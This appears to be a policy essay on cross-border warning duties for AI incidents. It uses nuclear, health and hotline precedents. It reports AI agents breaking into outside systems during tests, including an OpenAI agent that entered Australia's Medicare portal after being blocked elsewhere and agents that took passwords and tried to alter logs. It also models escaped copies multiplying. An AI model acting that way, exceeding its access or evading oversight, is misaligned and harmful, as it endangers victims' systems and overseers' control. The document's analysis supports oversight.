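The first-hand accounts of who warned whom do not quite agree. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* carries a statement from Irregular's spokesperson that the firm notified all the relevant laboratories in late July, with no separate date for each. Google confirms that Irregular notified it then. But Anthropic reports that it told Irregular, on 27 July, and that neither firm had known of the fault until Anthropic's review. The accounts could both be true if Anthropic's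 warning led Irregular to check its work for other clients, but that is a guess.

Anthropic moved fastest after discovering incidents. It stopped its hacking tests on the first day of its review, found all three incidents by the second, and began contacting the victims three days after that, with a weekend in between. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google told the three companies its model had entered, but decided it did not have to tell the public because the model had done no damage. It confirmed the break-ins only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported them. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* cites a spokesperson as saying that Google had also notified "authorities", but does not specify which authorities or when.

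Google's test for disclosure counts only the harm to the companies concerned, but disclosure can also help others find the same fault. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found break-ins going back to April. Within about ten days of the announcement, all four laboratories knew they had a problem.

Google's silence may well have endangered nobody. It could argue that the other laboratories already knew by the time it had to decide, and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular was insisting by 7 August that it had no open issues. But the silence left governments with a mistaken view of the incidents for seven weeks. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the public had heard of a string of separate breakouts when most of it was one problem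 at one supplier. A regulator might respond to separate breakouts by restricting the models, but to a supplier's problem by inspecting the contractor.

Only Irregular could see the whole pattern, and it had four clients to protect. *Irregular Won't Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit* (Mercer, 2026) reported that on 7 August the company would not say whether the fault had affected any other laboratory. Irregular later said that it had already told Google by then.

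### The Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent was researching Australian medical spending for an internal test. A government statistics site blocked its access to non-public data, so the agent tried the Medicare portal and got in. It read public and non-public files and wrote a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached personal records.

Documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November show how the news travelled, except for the meeting of 1 September, which is reported in Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). Times are Australian.

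| Date in 2026 | Who knew, and who told whom |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent enters the portal; nobody notices |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the break-in |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Australia's deputy prime minister and does not mention it |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
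| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's security staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the flaw exists |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public from New York |

The break-in happened on 18 June, US time, 83 days before OpenAI sent an email about it on 10 September. (The dates are 84 days apart, but they come from different time zones.) OpenAI took 54 days to notice the break-in and another 29 to send the email. The Australian government then took nine more days to get the news to the people who could coordinate a response.

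The form of the warning explains part of that last delay. OpenAI presented the matter as a "security vulnerability" and wrote to a mailbox that security researchers and other members of the public use to report flaws in the agency's websites. The agency's staff handled the email as they would any such report, and took several days to check whether the flaw was real. But the email also said that OpenAI's agent had already used the flaw to enter a government system, and an intrusion called for a quicker response than a researcher's tip.

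### What holds a warning back

OpenAI explained the 29 days by saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking is reasonable, because a false alarm wastes the victim's time. But a victim can check its own server faster than an outsider can. Services Australia needed four days, including a weekend, from the time it saw the email.

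Liability gives firms a reason to keep checking before they send a warning. Telling another company "our agent entered your system" is close to a confession, and Australia did set up a taskforce that considered whether OpenAI had committed a crime. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI was responsible. Lawyers therefore want to see such a message before the firm sends it. Outside counsel took part in OpenAI's response to the July break-in, and security consultants worked under them. American firms often use this arrangement because it can keep an investigator's findings out of a later lawsuit, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for it.

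In the United States, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, although this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule could protect AI firms from penalties only if they warn a victim within a day. It would have to preserve victims' right to compensation, or they would have little reason to support it.

Competition also gives firms a reason to stay silent, though its influence is harder to document because no firm would admit to it. After Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their incidents, US senator Bernie Sanders demanded that both pause development. Google, whose model had done much the same thing in the same tests, escaped that demand by saying nothing. A common duty to report would reduce the disadvantage of disclosing first.

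A warning can also expose a weakness that others could exploit. OpenAI followed the usual practice by telling JFrog privately about the flaws in the package server. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the companies its models had entered. This risk is a good reason to keep technical details from the public, but rarely a reason to delay the warning. A firm can tell the victim's security team how the agent got in, and tell governments and other laboratories only what kind of system is involved, when it got out and whom to call.

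### How fast the law requires a report

The legal deadlines for AI firms range from one day to fifteen.

| Rule | Whom the firm must tell | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
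| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services; a suitable law enforcement or public safety agency if life is at risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| US rules for nuclear power plants | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 1 hour after declaring an emergency, up to 24 hours for lesser events |

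None of the three AI rules requires a firm to tell a victim abroad, or the victim's government. If the Medicare break-in counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the European code, which OpenAI has signed, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 17 August, more than three weeks before it wrote to Australia. But the report would have gone to the EU's AI Office, and the code does not require the office to pass it on to the Australian government. California's law might not have required a report at all, because its definition of an incident mostly requires injury or damage. Data-breach laws do not solve the problem either, because they mainly apply to the organisation that held the data, which here was the victim.

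The nuclear rules are stricter than the table shows, because they limit the time for deciding whether there is an emergency as well as the time for reporting it. An American plant must be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of its instruments showing that a set limit has been passed, and to alert state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring it. The AI deadlines start only when a firm discovers an incident or establishes its model's part in it, so a firm that is slow to reach a conclusion has more time to report. No deadline was running during the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the Medicare break-in.

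It would be unfair to hold AI firms to a one-hour deadline now. A reactor operator has a written list of readings that count as an emergency, based on decades of experience, while OpenAI's on-call staff in June had to interpret agents leaving notes for one another. OpenAI has since promised a list of behaviours that require escalation, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Once such lists exist, regulators could reasonably require firms to report the listed behaviours within hours.

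### A system that doubles every day

How much the deadlines matter depends on whether the incident is still growing. Take a hypothetical AI system that escapes with 10 copies running and doubles its number every day. After t days the number of copies is

N = 10 × 2ᵗ

If a system starts with 10 copies and the number doubles every day, a firm that reports within an hour does so while there are still about 10. After 24 hours there are 20. There are 40 at the shortest European deadline (two days), 80 at New York's (72 hours), and 320 at the European deadline for a cybersecurity breach (five days). By day 10 there are 10,240, and by day 15, the general deadline in California, there are 327,680.

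In practice, growth would stop well before that, because a runaway system could use only the specialised machines it managed to rent or break into. If it got 5,000 suitable machines and ran one copy on each, it would fill them during the ninth day. Extending the deadline from 10 days to 15 would therefore hardly affect the number of copies, though it would give the existing ones five more days to do damage. Extending it from one day to five would still multiply the number of copies by 16.

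Time lost before the report matters in the same way. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet on 8 July, and the alert that led to their discovery came on 19 July. If a system had started with 10 copies and doubled daily for those 11 days, it would have reached 20,480 copies, or as many as its machines could run, before any deadline began to run. While that growth lasts, each day saved halves the number of copies, whether the firm notices sooner or reports sooner.

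The European code sets its deadlines by the type of harm, so a system that is spreading fast but has hurt nobody does not trigger the shortest one. California's 24-hour rule suits an emergency better because it covers danger still to come, but only danger of death or serious injury. A better rule would depend on whether the system is still running outside the firm's control. If it is, the firm would send a short notice within hours, naming a person to call, and fill in the rest later. The European code already allows staged reports like this, with updates at least every four weeks while an incident remains open and a final report within 60 days of its end.

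### Proposals for mandatory reports

Governments began asking for such duties in the autumn. On 10 November Australia published 18 recommendations from its investigation, including mandatory reporting of dangerous AI behaviour, according to UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026). On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an urgent international agreement under which developers would report incidents quickly and let independent experts monitor them. Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026) reports that he hopes to agree a global "compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed the proposal.

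Until governments turn these proposals into law, much depends on firms' voluntary commitments. In its plan after the July break-in, OpenAI commits to deciding who has the authority to stop a test, isolate a system and coordinate notices to affected parties "where appropriate". The words "where appropriate" leave the firm free to do what it did with Australia. A commitment to notify every identified victim within a day would be easy to write, and outsiders could check whether the firm kept it.

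Employees can also carry a warning out of a firm. SB 53 protects staff at large AI developers who work on serious safety risks from punishment for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It also requires the developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection covers reports to managers with the power to act, California's attorney general and federal authorities. It would not cover an employee who wrote to the Australian government, or Irregular's staff, since their employer does not develop the models. In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened a confidential channel for people with a professional connection to a model's developer, which could include a contractor's employees.

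Such channels would probably have made little difference to the break-in at Hugging Face. The on-call staff who looked into the alert of 27 June saw no need to stop the test, so they would have had no reason to warn anyone. In the Medicare case, however, OpenAI's security team had the essential facts on record for 29 days, and an employee with a protected way to contact the victim might have warned it weeks earlier.

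The most likely failure at this stage is that a firm identifies a victim abroad but keeps investigating before it sends a warning, and then sends it to an address that nobody with authority reads. The first sign would be an entry in the firm's incident log that is more than a day old, names an outside victim and records no reply from that victim. OpenAI's board or an outside auditor could have looked for such an entry on 13 August, four weeks before the email to Services Australia.

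## Warning other states

A government that learns of an incident on its territory must decide whether to warn the countries in danger. It may not want to, for fear of travel and trade bans like those imposed during the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Chernobyl is the best-documented case of a government that kept silent.

### Chernobyl, 26 to 28 April 1986

The Soviet leadership was itself misinformed at first. The energy ministry claimed in its first report that the fire was out by 3.30 am and that nobody needed to leave the nearby town of Pripyat, according to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), but the reactor burned until 10 May.

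The timeline below draws on The Spokesman-Review's *Chernobyl Timeline* and the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986). Times are given in Moscow time, two hours ahead of Swedish time according to WISE International.

| Moscow time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 April, 1.23 am | Reactor 4 explodes |
| 27 April | The authorities evacuate Pripyat; the cloud reaches Vilnius; radiation starts to rise at some Swedish stations |
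| 28 April, about noon | Sweden's radiation institute hears of an alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant |
| 12.30 pm | The institute's emergency task force meets |
| 2.15 pm | Sweden's defence research institute hears of the alarm and analyses an air filter from Stockholm |
| About 3 pm | The defence institute reports a reactor accident and lists five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl |
| 9 pm | Moscow television announces an accident at Chernobyl |

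Staff at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant first suspected that the radiation came from their own plant. Gate monitors had gone off as employees left after crossing open ground, so the plant declared an alert and sent home everyone it could spare. Jensen and Lindhe report in *Monitoring the fallout* that similar readings along Sweden's east coast soon pointed to a source elsewhere. The mix of radioactive substances on an air filter in Stockholm could only have come from a reactor, and wind data showed that the air had crossed the western Soviet Union.

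The Swedes needed only three hours to get from the first call to a list that included Chernobyl, because they had built the filter network years earlier to detect secret nuclear tests. But they had also lost a day, because some of their 25 permanent radiation stations recorded the rise on 27 April and nobody began collecting the readings systematically until the next morning.

Soviet officials denied for six hours that anything had happened, according to Time. The four-sentence television announcement came nearly 68 hours after the explosion and omitted the time of the accident and the amount of radiation. Even so, a Western diplomat told UPI (1986) that saying anything at all was "a big step forward" for the Soviet Union.

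The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had met that day. In the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986), the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, calls for a quick statement. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, says the Americans will notice the cloud anyway. Andrei Gromyko suggests giving special information to friendly countries that have bought Soviet reactors, and Gorbachev answers that the Soviet public comes first. Nobody in the record proposes warning the countries downwind, although the prime minister mentions that the cloud had reached Vilnius the day before.

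The Soviet Union's silence about the Chernobyl accident did limited harm in Sweden. In areas where the grass was too contaminated, farmers kept their cows indoors, and radioactive iodine in dairy milk stayed well below the limit. Countries that were closer to the reactor or had fewer instruments were at greater risk from a late warning.

### The Early Notification Convention

Governments adopted a treaty on such warnings on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion. It came into force a month later and now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

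The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires governments to warn other states about accidents involving reactors, fuel plants, waste stores, transport or the use of radioactive sources. The duty applies when an accident has released radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The government must then notify the IAEA and the states at risk "forthwith", and can warn those states directly or through the IAEA. It must also send whatever data it has on the cause, the release, the weather and the measures taken, and keep that data up to date. Every party names a contact point that is staffed around the clock.

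The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located" but excludes nuclear weapons and weapons tests. States may notify others of accidents involving these, but they don't have to. The declarations the IAEA published with the Convention show that this exclusion was contentious. India wanted every accident covered, civil or military, and signed only because the five nuclear-weapon states had promised to report all of theirs. Britain confirmed its promise in writing. Egypt's declaration describes these promises as voluntary.

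The treaty sets no deadline in hours and no penalty. A party can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but states may opt out of this provision, and the United States, the Soviet Union, China and France did.

If the Convention had existed in April 1986, Soviet officials could have argued on the first day that their reports showed no release worth mentioning. That argument would have failed once the radioactive cloud was over Vilnius, so a government that obeyed the Convention would have given Sweden up to a day's notice.

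### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

A harder test of the Convention came in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal found in spent nuclear fuel. They detected almost no other radioactive material with it, which ruled out a reactor accident and suggested that it came from a plant that reprocesses fuel. France's radiation protection institute calculated from wind patterns that 100 to 300 terabecquerels had escaped in late September, somewhere between the Volga and the Urals.

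That area contains Mayak, a Russian reprocessing plant. The Soviet Union hid a 1957 explosion there for about three decades. Russia's weather service published readings from a station near Mayak that were almost a thousand times the previous month's. Rosatom, the state nuclear company, denied that any of its plants was responsible. A Russian commission suggested that the ruthenium came from a satellite burning up in the atmosphere, but the IAEA had found no record of a satellite containing ruthenium falling at that time. The IAEA asked governments in the region whether they knew of an accident, and none reported one.

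The levels over Europe were harmless, so even a government that knew it was the source could have argued that the release had no "radiological safety significance" for anyone else. Italy had foreseen a problem of this kind in 1986, when it declared the cross-border condition unsatisfactory and asked for a duty to report every accident. The harmless levels probably also explain why other governments did not press Russia harder.

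The case exposes another gap, because nothing obliges a state that has sent no data to answer questions. Under the Convention, the IAEA passes on warnings that it receives, and a state that has sent data must answer questions about that data.

### What the health regulations add

The International Health Regulations impose such a duty. Articles 6 to 10 divide reporting among the affected state, other states and WHO.

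- Article 6 gives a government 24 hours to notify WHO once it has assessed an event with the four questions of Annex 2 and found that it may be an international emergency.
- Article 7 requires it to share all relevant information about an unusual event that may be an international emergency, whatever the cause, which includes a laboratory leak or an attack.
- Article 8 covers events that are still too unclear to assess.
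- Article 9 allows WHO to act on unofficial reports, such as news stories or messages from doctors. It also asks other governments to tell WHO within 24 hours if they find a danger abroad through exported cases or contaminated goods.
- Article 10 obliges WHO to put such reports to the government concerned, which must give a first reply within 24 hours.

The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows that amendments adopted in 2024 strengthened two of these articles by changing "may" to "should". Under Article 8, a government should now keep WHO informed of an unclear event. Under Article 10, if a government refuses WHO's help, WHO should now share what it knows with other states when the risk is great enough. The new text has been current since 19 September 2025, according to WHO.

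WHO still has no power to enter or punish a country. On 1 January 2020 it asked China about a cluster of pneumonia in Wuhan, and it received the first official information on 3 January, later than the rules allow. China did answer, however, whereas the IAEA obtained no answer about the ruthenium.

### SARS and Omicron

SARS strongly influenced Articles 7, 9 and 10. The disease appeared in Guangdong, China, in November 2002. The regulations then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report it and did not. On 10 February 2003 WHO heard rumours of a deadly outbreak and asked the government about them. The next day the government acknowledged 305 cases and five deaths. Later that month a doctor who had treated patients in Guangdong stayed at a Hong Kong hotel, where he infected guests who took the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

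The concealment continued in Beijing until a retired army surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists in April that the city's hospitals had far more cases than the health ministry admitted. On 20 April the government raised Beijing's count from 37 to 339 and dismissed the health minister and the mayor. SARS infected about 8,100 people worldwide and killed 774.

South Africa, by contrast, reported a heavily mutated coronavirus, later named Omicron, to WHO on 24 November 2021, after its scientists found it. Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries the next day, and the United States and the European Union followed within days, against WHO's advice. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill at sequencing viruses. Dutch laboratories then found the variant in samples from 19 and 23 November, so it had been in Europe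 before South Africa reported it.

Each ban was understandable, since nobody yet knew how dangerous the variant was and a ban might give the government a few days to prepare. But the harm fell mainly on the countries that had looked for the variant and reported it. An official elsewhere who finds the next one therefore has reason to hesitate before reporting it.

### When silence pays

Let *q* be the chance that a government will be found out if it conceals an incident, *S* its loss if that happens, and *R* the cost of reporting. A government that considers only its own interests reports when

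q × S > R

*S* includes the bans that would have followed an honest report, plus the loss of trust and any penalty for hiding the incident. If *R* is 10 and *S* is 20, the government reports only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 50%.

Independent detection is the most promising way to change the result. Suppose several monitors each have a 20% chance of tracing an incident to its source, independently of one another. With *n* monitors,

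q = 1 − 0.8ⁿ

Three monitors give 49% and four give 59%, so in this example the fourth makes reporting worthwhile. With a single monitor, *S* would have to exceed 50 to make reporting worthwhile, and sovereign states rarely agree to penalties five times the loss from an honest report. Dobrynin's remark to the Politburo was an argument about *q*, although Gorbachev had asked for a quick statement before Dobrynin spoke.

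Detecting an incident is easier than tracing it to its source. If other states have a 95% chance of noticing a release and, once they notice it, a 20% chance of proving where it came from, the probability *q* that they do both is 19%. The ruthenium release was likewise easier to detect than to trace. After the Chernobyl accident, the Swedes had only a list of five possible sites, but the cloud was so large that the Soviet Union could not have denied the release for long.

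The penalty can also discourage reporting. A government that has already hidden an incident for a week has more to lose by confessing if *S* is high. A rule that reduces the penalty for late reports made before the incident is discovered would give that government more reason to confess.

Lowering *R* works best if only the states that report benefit. If other states agree to shorter bans for everyone, *R* might fall from 10 to 6 and *S* from 20 to 16, lowering the threshold to 37.5%. If they reserve the shorter bans for governments that reported, *S* stays at 20 and the threshold falls to 30%. Confidentiality also lowers *R*. Under Article 11 of the health regulations, WHO generally does not share a notification with other states until it declares an emergency or they need the information to protect themselves.

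The formula wrongly treats a state as a single decision-maker. Chernobyl's director told Moscow that the reactor was undamaged. If a report must pass through three officials, each with an 80% chance of passing on bad news, it reaches the top only 51% of the time. Jiang's letter bypassed the chain of officials, which is a good reason to let an international body accept reports from individuals.

### What exists for AI

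No treaty obliges a government to warn another about an AI incident. The closest existing arrangement is the Budapest Convention on cybercrime's round-the-clock contact network, which serves criminal investigations and is open only to the convention's members.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 found little existing basis for coordination, according to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026). Developers lack standard procedures for reporting serious incidents, so problems often stay inside a firm until they become scandals. There is also no credible way to verify what firms or governments claim about their models, which makes treaties hard to sustain.

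The UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, work more on understanding AI than on emergencies. The UN has set up its scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The OECD published a common format for describing AI incidents in 2025, and it collects voluntary reports from firms on how they manage risk. None of these efforts provides a way to alert officials urgently at any hour. Chatham House suggests that the UN's technology office could write a procedure for cross-border AI incidents without waiting for a treaty.

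An article in Just Security proposes going further by having national AI safety institutes, including China's counterpart, commit to exchanging incident data within 24 to 48 hours whenever harm crosses a border. Governments would also sign notification agreements that oblige each to respond as far as its laws allow. The article argues that both measures could start within months because they need no new organisation.

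The proposal's main example, the Grok case, is a poor fit because the images were public and governments reacted within days. They had warning but failed to act together. The Medicare break-in supports the proposal better, because Australia learned of it only when OpenAI wrote. Even there, an agreement between governments would have helped only if OpenAI had first told the US government. A notification treaty for AI therefore needs a domestic law that requires firms to report.

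The Grok case is more useful as evidence about *R*. Malaysia and Indonesia banned the chatbot, and a government that reports an incident at one of its own firms should expect some countries to do the same. *q* is low because an escaped agent leaves nothing like a radioactive cloud for a neighbour to measure, and even its victims may not notice it. Computing providers and cyber response teams could do the monitoring if they shared technical signs of an intrusion quickly enough for others to search their own records.

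A treaty could borrow its list of data from Article 5 of the nuclear convention. The right-hand column below is one possible adaptation.

| Nuclear convention | AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| Time, place and nature of the accident | When control failed, and on whose machines |
| Facility or activity | The developer, the model and its task |
| Cause and likely development | Suspected fault, and what the agents are trying to do |
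| Form and quantity of the release | Number of copies, stolen passwords, whether model weights got out |
| Weather and water conditions | Networks and accounts that the agents can reach |
| Monitoring results | Addresses and file traces that others can search for |
| Protective measures | Machines cut off, passwords cancelled |
| Predicted behaviour of the release | Expected growth and likely next targets |

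### A treaty now, or after a disaster

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that binding agreement is close to impossible until a crisis makes inaction too damaging. The United States sees no reason to constrain its industry by treaty, and China cannot accept inspectors who would need access to model weights. The paper cites Chernobyl, the 2008 financial crisis and the 2017 WannaCry computer worm, each of which led to rules or institutions that governments had previously failed to create.

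Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, replies in effect that AI may not allow time to learn from a disaster. Nuclear and health officials built their arrangements over decades, whereas an AI emergency could be more severe and unfold much faster. He proposes a registry in which firms, computing providers and governments file in advance what they would do in given scenarios. Some would post a bond and forfeit it if they failed to act. Such bonds are one of the few practical ways to raise *S*.

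Wilkinson and colleagues' argument is strongest against treaties that limit what states may build. A duty to warn requires much less, since no inspector has to see model weights and a government keeps full control of its own industry. But a warning still reveals that a national champion has failed, and no government has yet offered to accept a legal duty to give one.

The two precedents suggest that states should draft agreements before a disaster, even if they sign them only afterwards. The IAEA had issued voluntary guidelines on cross-border releases in January 1985, which gave the negotiators of 1986 something to build on. Governments had been revising the health regulations since 1995, without much urgency, until SARS prompted them to finish by 2005. Chatham House adds that the United States had a draft on phasing down certain refrigerant gases ready years before states agreed to it in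 2016.

An AI agreement could start with a few countries that host developers or large data centres. The nuclear convention needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, and several governments, including the Soviet one, applied it provisionally from the day they signed. An AI agreement would probably leave out military systems, as the nuclear powers left out their weapons even after Chernobyl, but a voluntary promise to report incidents involving them would be better than nothing.

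Without such an agreement, the state with the facts will probably stay silent while it checks them, and a victim or a neighbour will raise the alarm instead. In the four-country case, a sign of this would be that D asked A whether the intrusion began with one of A's firms, and a day later had neither an answer nor the name of an official who was looking into it.

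## Keeping an accident from being taken for an attack

While D waits for A's answer, it has to decide whether someone is attacking it. A hospital has lost its records, and the rental accounts lead to a firm in A. If D's foreign ministry telephones A, an official there will truthfully deny any part in the intrusion, but he would also deny it if A had ordered an attack. D could use the firm's logs to find out whether this is an attack, but they are in A, and D has only until hour 48 to save the last clean backup.

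The route an intrusion takes through computer networks can make officials suspect the wrong party. In February 1998, while the United States was moving forces to the Gulf for possible strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. Some of the traffic came through the United Arab Emirates, and senior officials feared that Iraq was responsible. Investigators eventually traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them.

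Escaped AI agents make this kind of mistake more likely because they can behave like professional spies. OpenAI's agents took passwords from Hugging Face and tried to alter logs, and an investigator who didn't know about the test would have seen both as signs of a deliberate attack. If D draws that conclusion, it might break into and disable the rented machines in B and C. B and C would then see damage caused by D, and D would tell them it was only defending itself.

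### What a denial is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that D thinks an attack and an accident equally likely. An innocent government always denies involvement, and a guilty one does so 95% of the time. After a denial, the probability of an attack is

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 1) ≈ 49%

D has learned almost nothing. A detailed message that helps D stop the intrusion is much better evidence, because an attacker would rarely want to send one. If an innocent government sends such a message in time in 60% of cases and an attacker in 5%, the probability of an attack after D receives it is

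0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.60) ≈ 8%

If no message comes, the probability rises to

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.40) ≈ 70%

Let D lose twice as much by retaliating for an accident as by failing to answer a real attack. It should then retaliate only if the probability of an attack, p, satisfies

p > 2 × (1 − p), or p > 67%

In this example, D holds back if it receives the message and retaliates if it doesn't. But if the two countries had no arrangement for such messages, and innocent governments managed to send one only 10% of the time, silence would be weak evidence of an attack. D would put the probability of an attack at about 51% and wait. A channel that everyone expects to work can therefore do more harm than having no channel if it fails during an emergency.

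### The links between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, sent his coded cables home through Western Union, which collected them by bicycle. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. It carried typed text instead of speech, and each side wrote in its own language, so that the receiver could translate carefully and think before replying.

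The hotline proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel said was a mistake, and American carriers sent aircraft towards it. Soviet commanders could have read the flight as the start of an American intervention. President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that the aircraft were only going to investigate, and asked the Soviet leaders to inform the proper parties. The Soviet leaders passed the message to Egypt.

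A hotline does not oblige anyone to use it. In September 1971 the two governments added duties, in an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war:

- Each must notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. The owner of the weapon must also try to make it harmless or destroy it.
- Each must report unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they could create such a risk.
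- Each must announce in advance any missile launch that will go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

The first duty covers "unexplained" incidents, so a government cannot delay its warning until it knows the cause. The second applies to the state that sees the danger, so in the four-country case D would have to ask A about the strange traffic before deciding what it meant. The third is harder to adapt, because no firm can announce where its agents will escape to. But a firm could register the internet addresses from which it runs hacking tests. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had broken in, but it might have found out from a register within minutes if the agents' traffic had come from a listed address.

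Under an agreement of September 1987, the United States opened a risk reduction centre in the State Department and the Soviet Union opened one in its defence ministry. Staff at the centres work around the clock and exchange notices, such as warnings of missile launches, in fixed formats that are easy to translate. This routine work keeps the link working and lets either side report a test without contacting a president.

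In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the link to cover serious cyber incidents, and this extension is the closest precedent for an AI channel. The United States used it in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. The accusation arrived promptly, but the two governments could not use the link to establish whether it was true, and Russia continued to deny interfering.

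### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia and other countries weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the crews of Russia's warning radars. They saw a large rocket rising from the Norwegian coast and thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. Even a single missile could have been the start of an attack, because an explosion high in the atmosphere could blind the radars before the main strike.

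The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who opened the briefcase that links Russia's leaders to their nuclear forces. Within minutes the radar crews saw that the rocket was moving away from Russia, and it fell into the sea near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch. Specialists still disagree about how close Russia came to a mistake. Relations with the United States were fairly good that winter, and nothing else suggested an attack.

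The Norwegians gave an accurate and early warning, but it went to an office with no role in tracking missiles. OpenAI's email to Services Australia similarly failed to reach the right people, and it was also late. Both senders could have asked the people who would have to act on the warning to acknowledge it.

Sharing more information would also have helped. In 1998 the American and Russian presidents agreed to exchange data from their missile-warning systems. In 2000 the two countries signed a plan for a joint centre in Moscow, where officers from both would work side by side, but it never opened.

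### Unanswered calls to Beijing

The United States and China have had a direct line between their presidents since 1998. It did not help on 1 April 2001, when an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American aircraft landed on Hainan without permission. The American ambassador spent about twelve hours trying to get a meeting with a senior Chinese official. China held the 24 crew members for eleven days.

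China has also closed channels in protest. After Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled talks between senior commanders and suspended meetings on safety at sea. The two countries agreed to reopen military contacts in November 2023, but exchanges remained limited, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

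In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. China said it was a weather balloon that had blown off course, while American officials called it a spy balloon. The US defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart that day, which would have given China a chance to explain the accident it claimed. Beijing declined because, in its view, the shooting had created the wrong atmosphere.

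Chinese officials have a serious objection to crisis lines, which they compare to seat belts for a speeding driver. If a telephone call can settle every collision, American ships and aircraft may operate closer to China. Similarly, AI laboratories might test more freely if a government can apologise for their accidents. That risk seems small, because an AI system's escape would still bring the laboratory lawsuits and lost customers, but it is a reason to attach duties to a communication channel, as the 1971 agreement did.

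Military contacts have improved since then. Defence officials from both countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 as a working group on crisis communication. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) counts this as the group's fourth meeting. UA.News calls it the first, perhaps because it was the first since September, when Beijing announced that the two sides would finish a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. The Pentagon said the officials discussed extra channels and faster exchange of information, but gave no details of any agreement. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that the memorandum was still unfinished by early December and that differing views within the US administration had slowed it.

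### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but announced no agreement. That November, President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their pledge did not cover how to report an accident.

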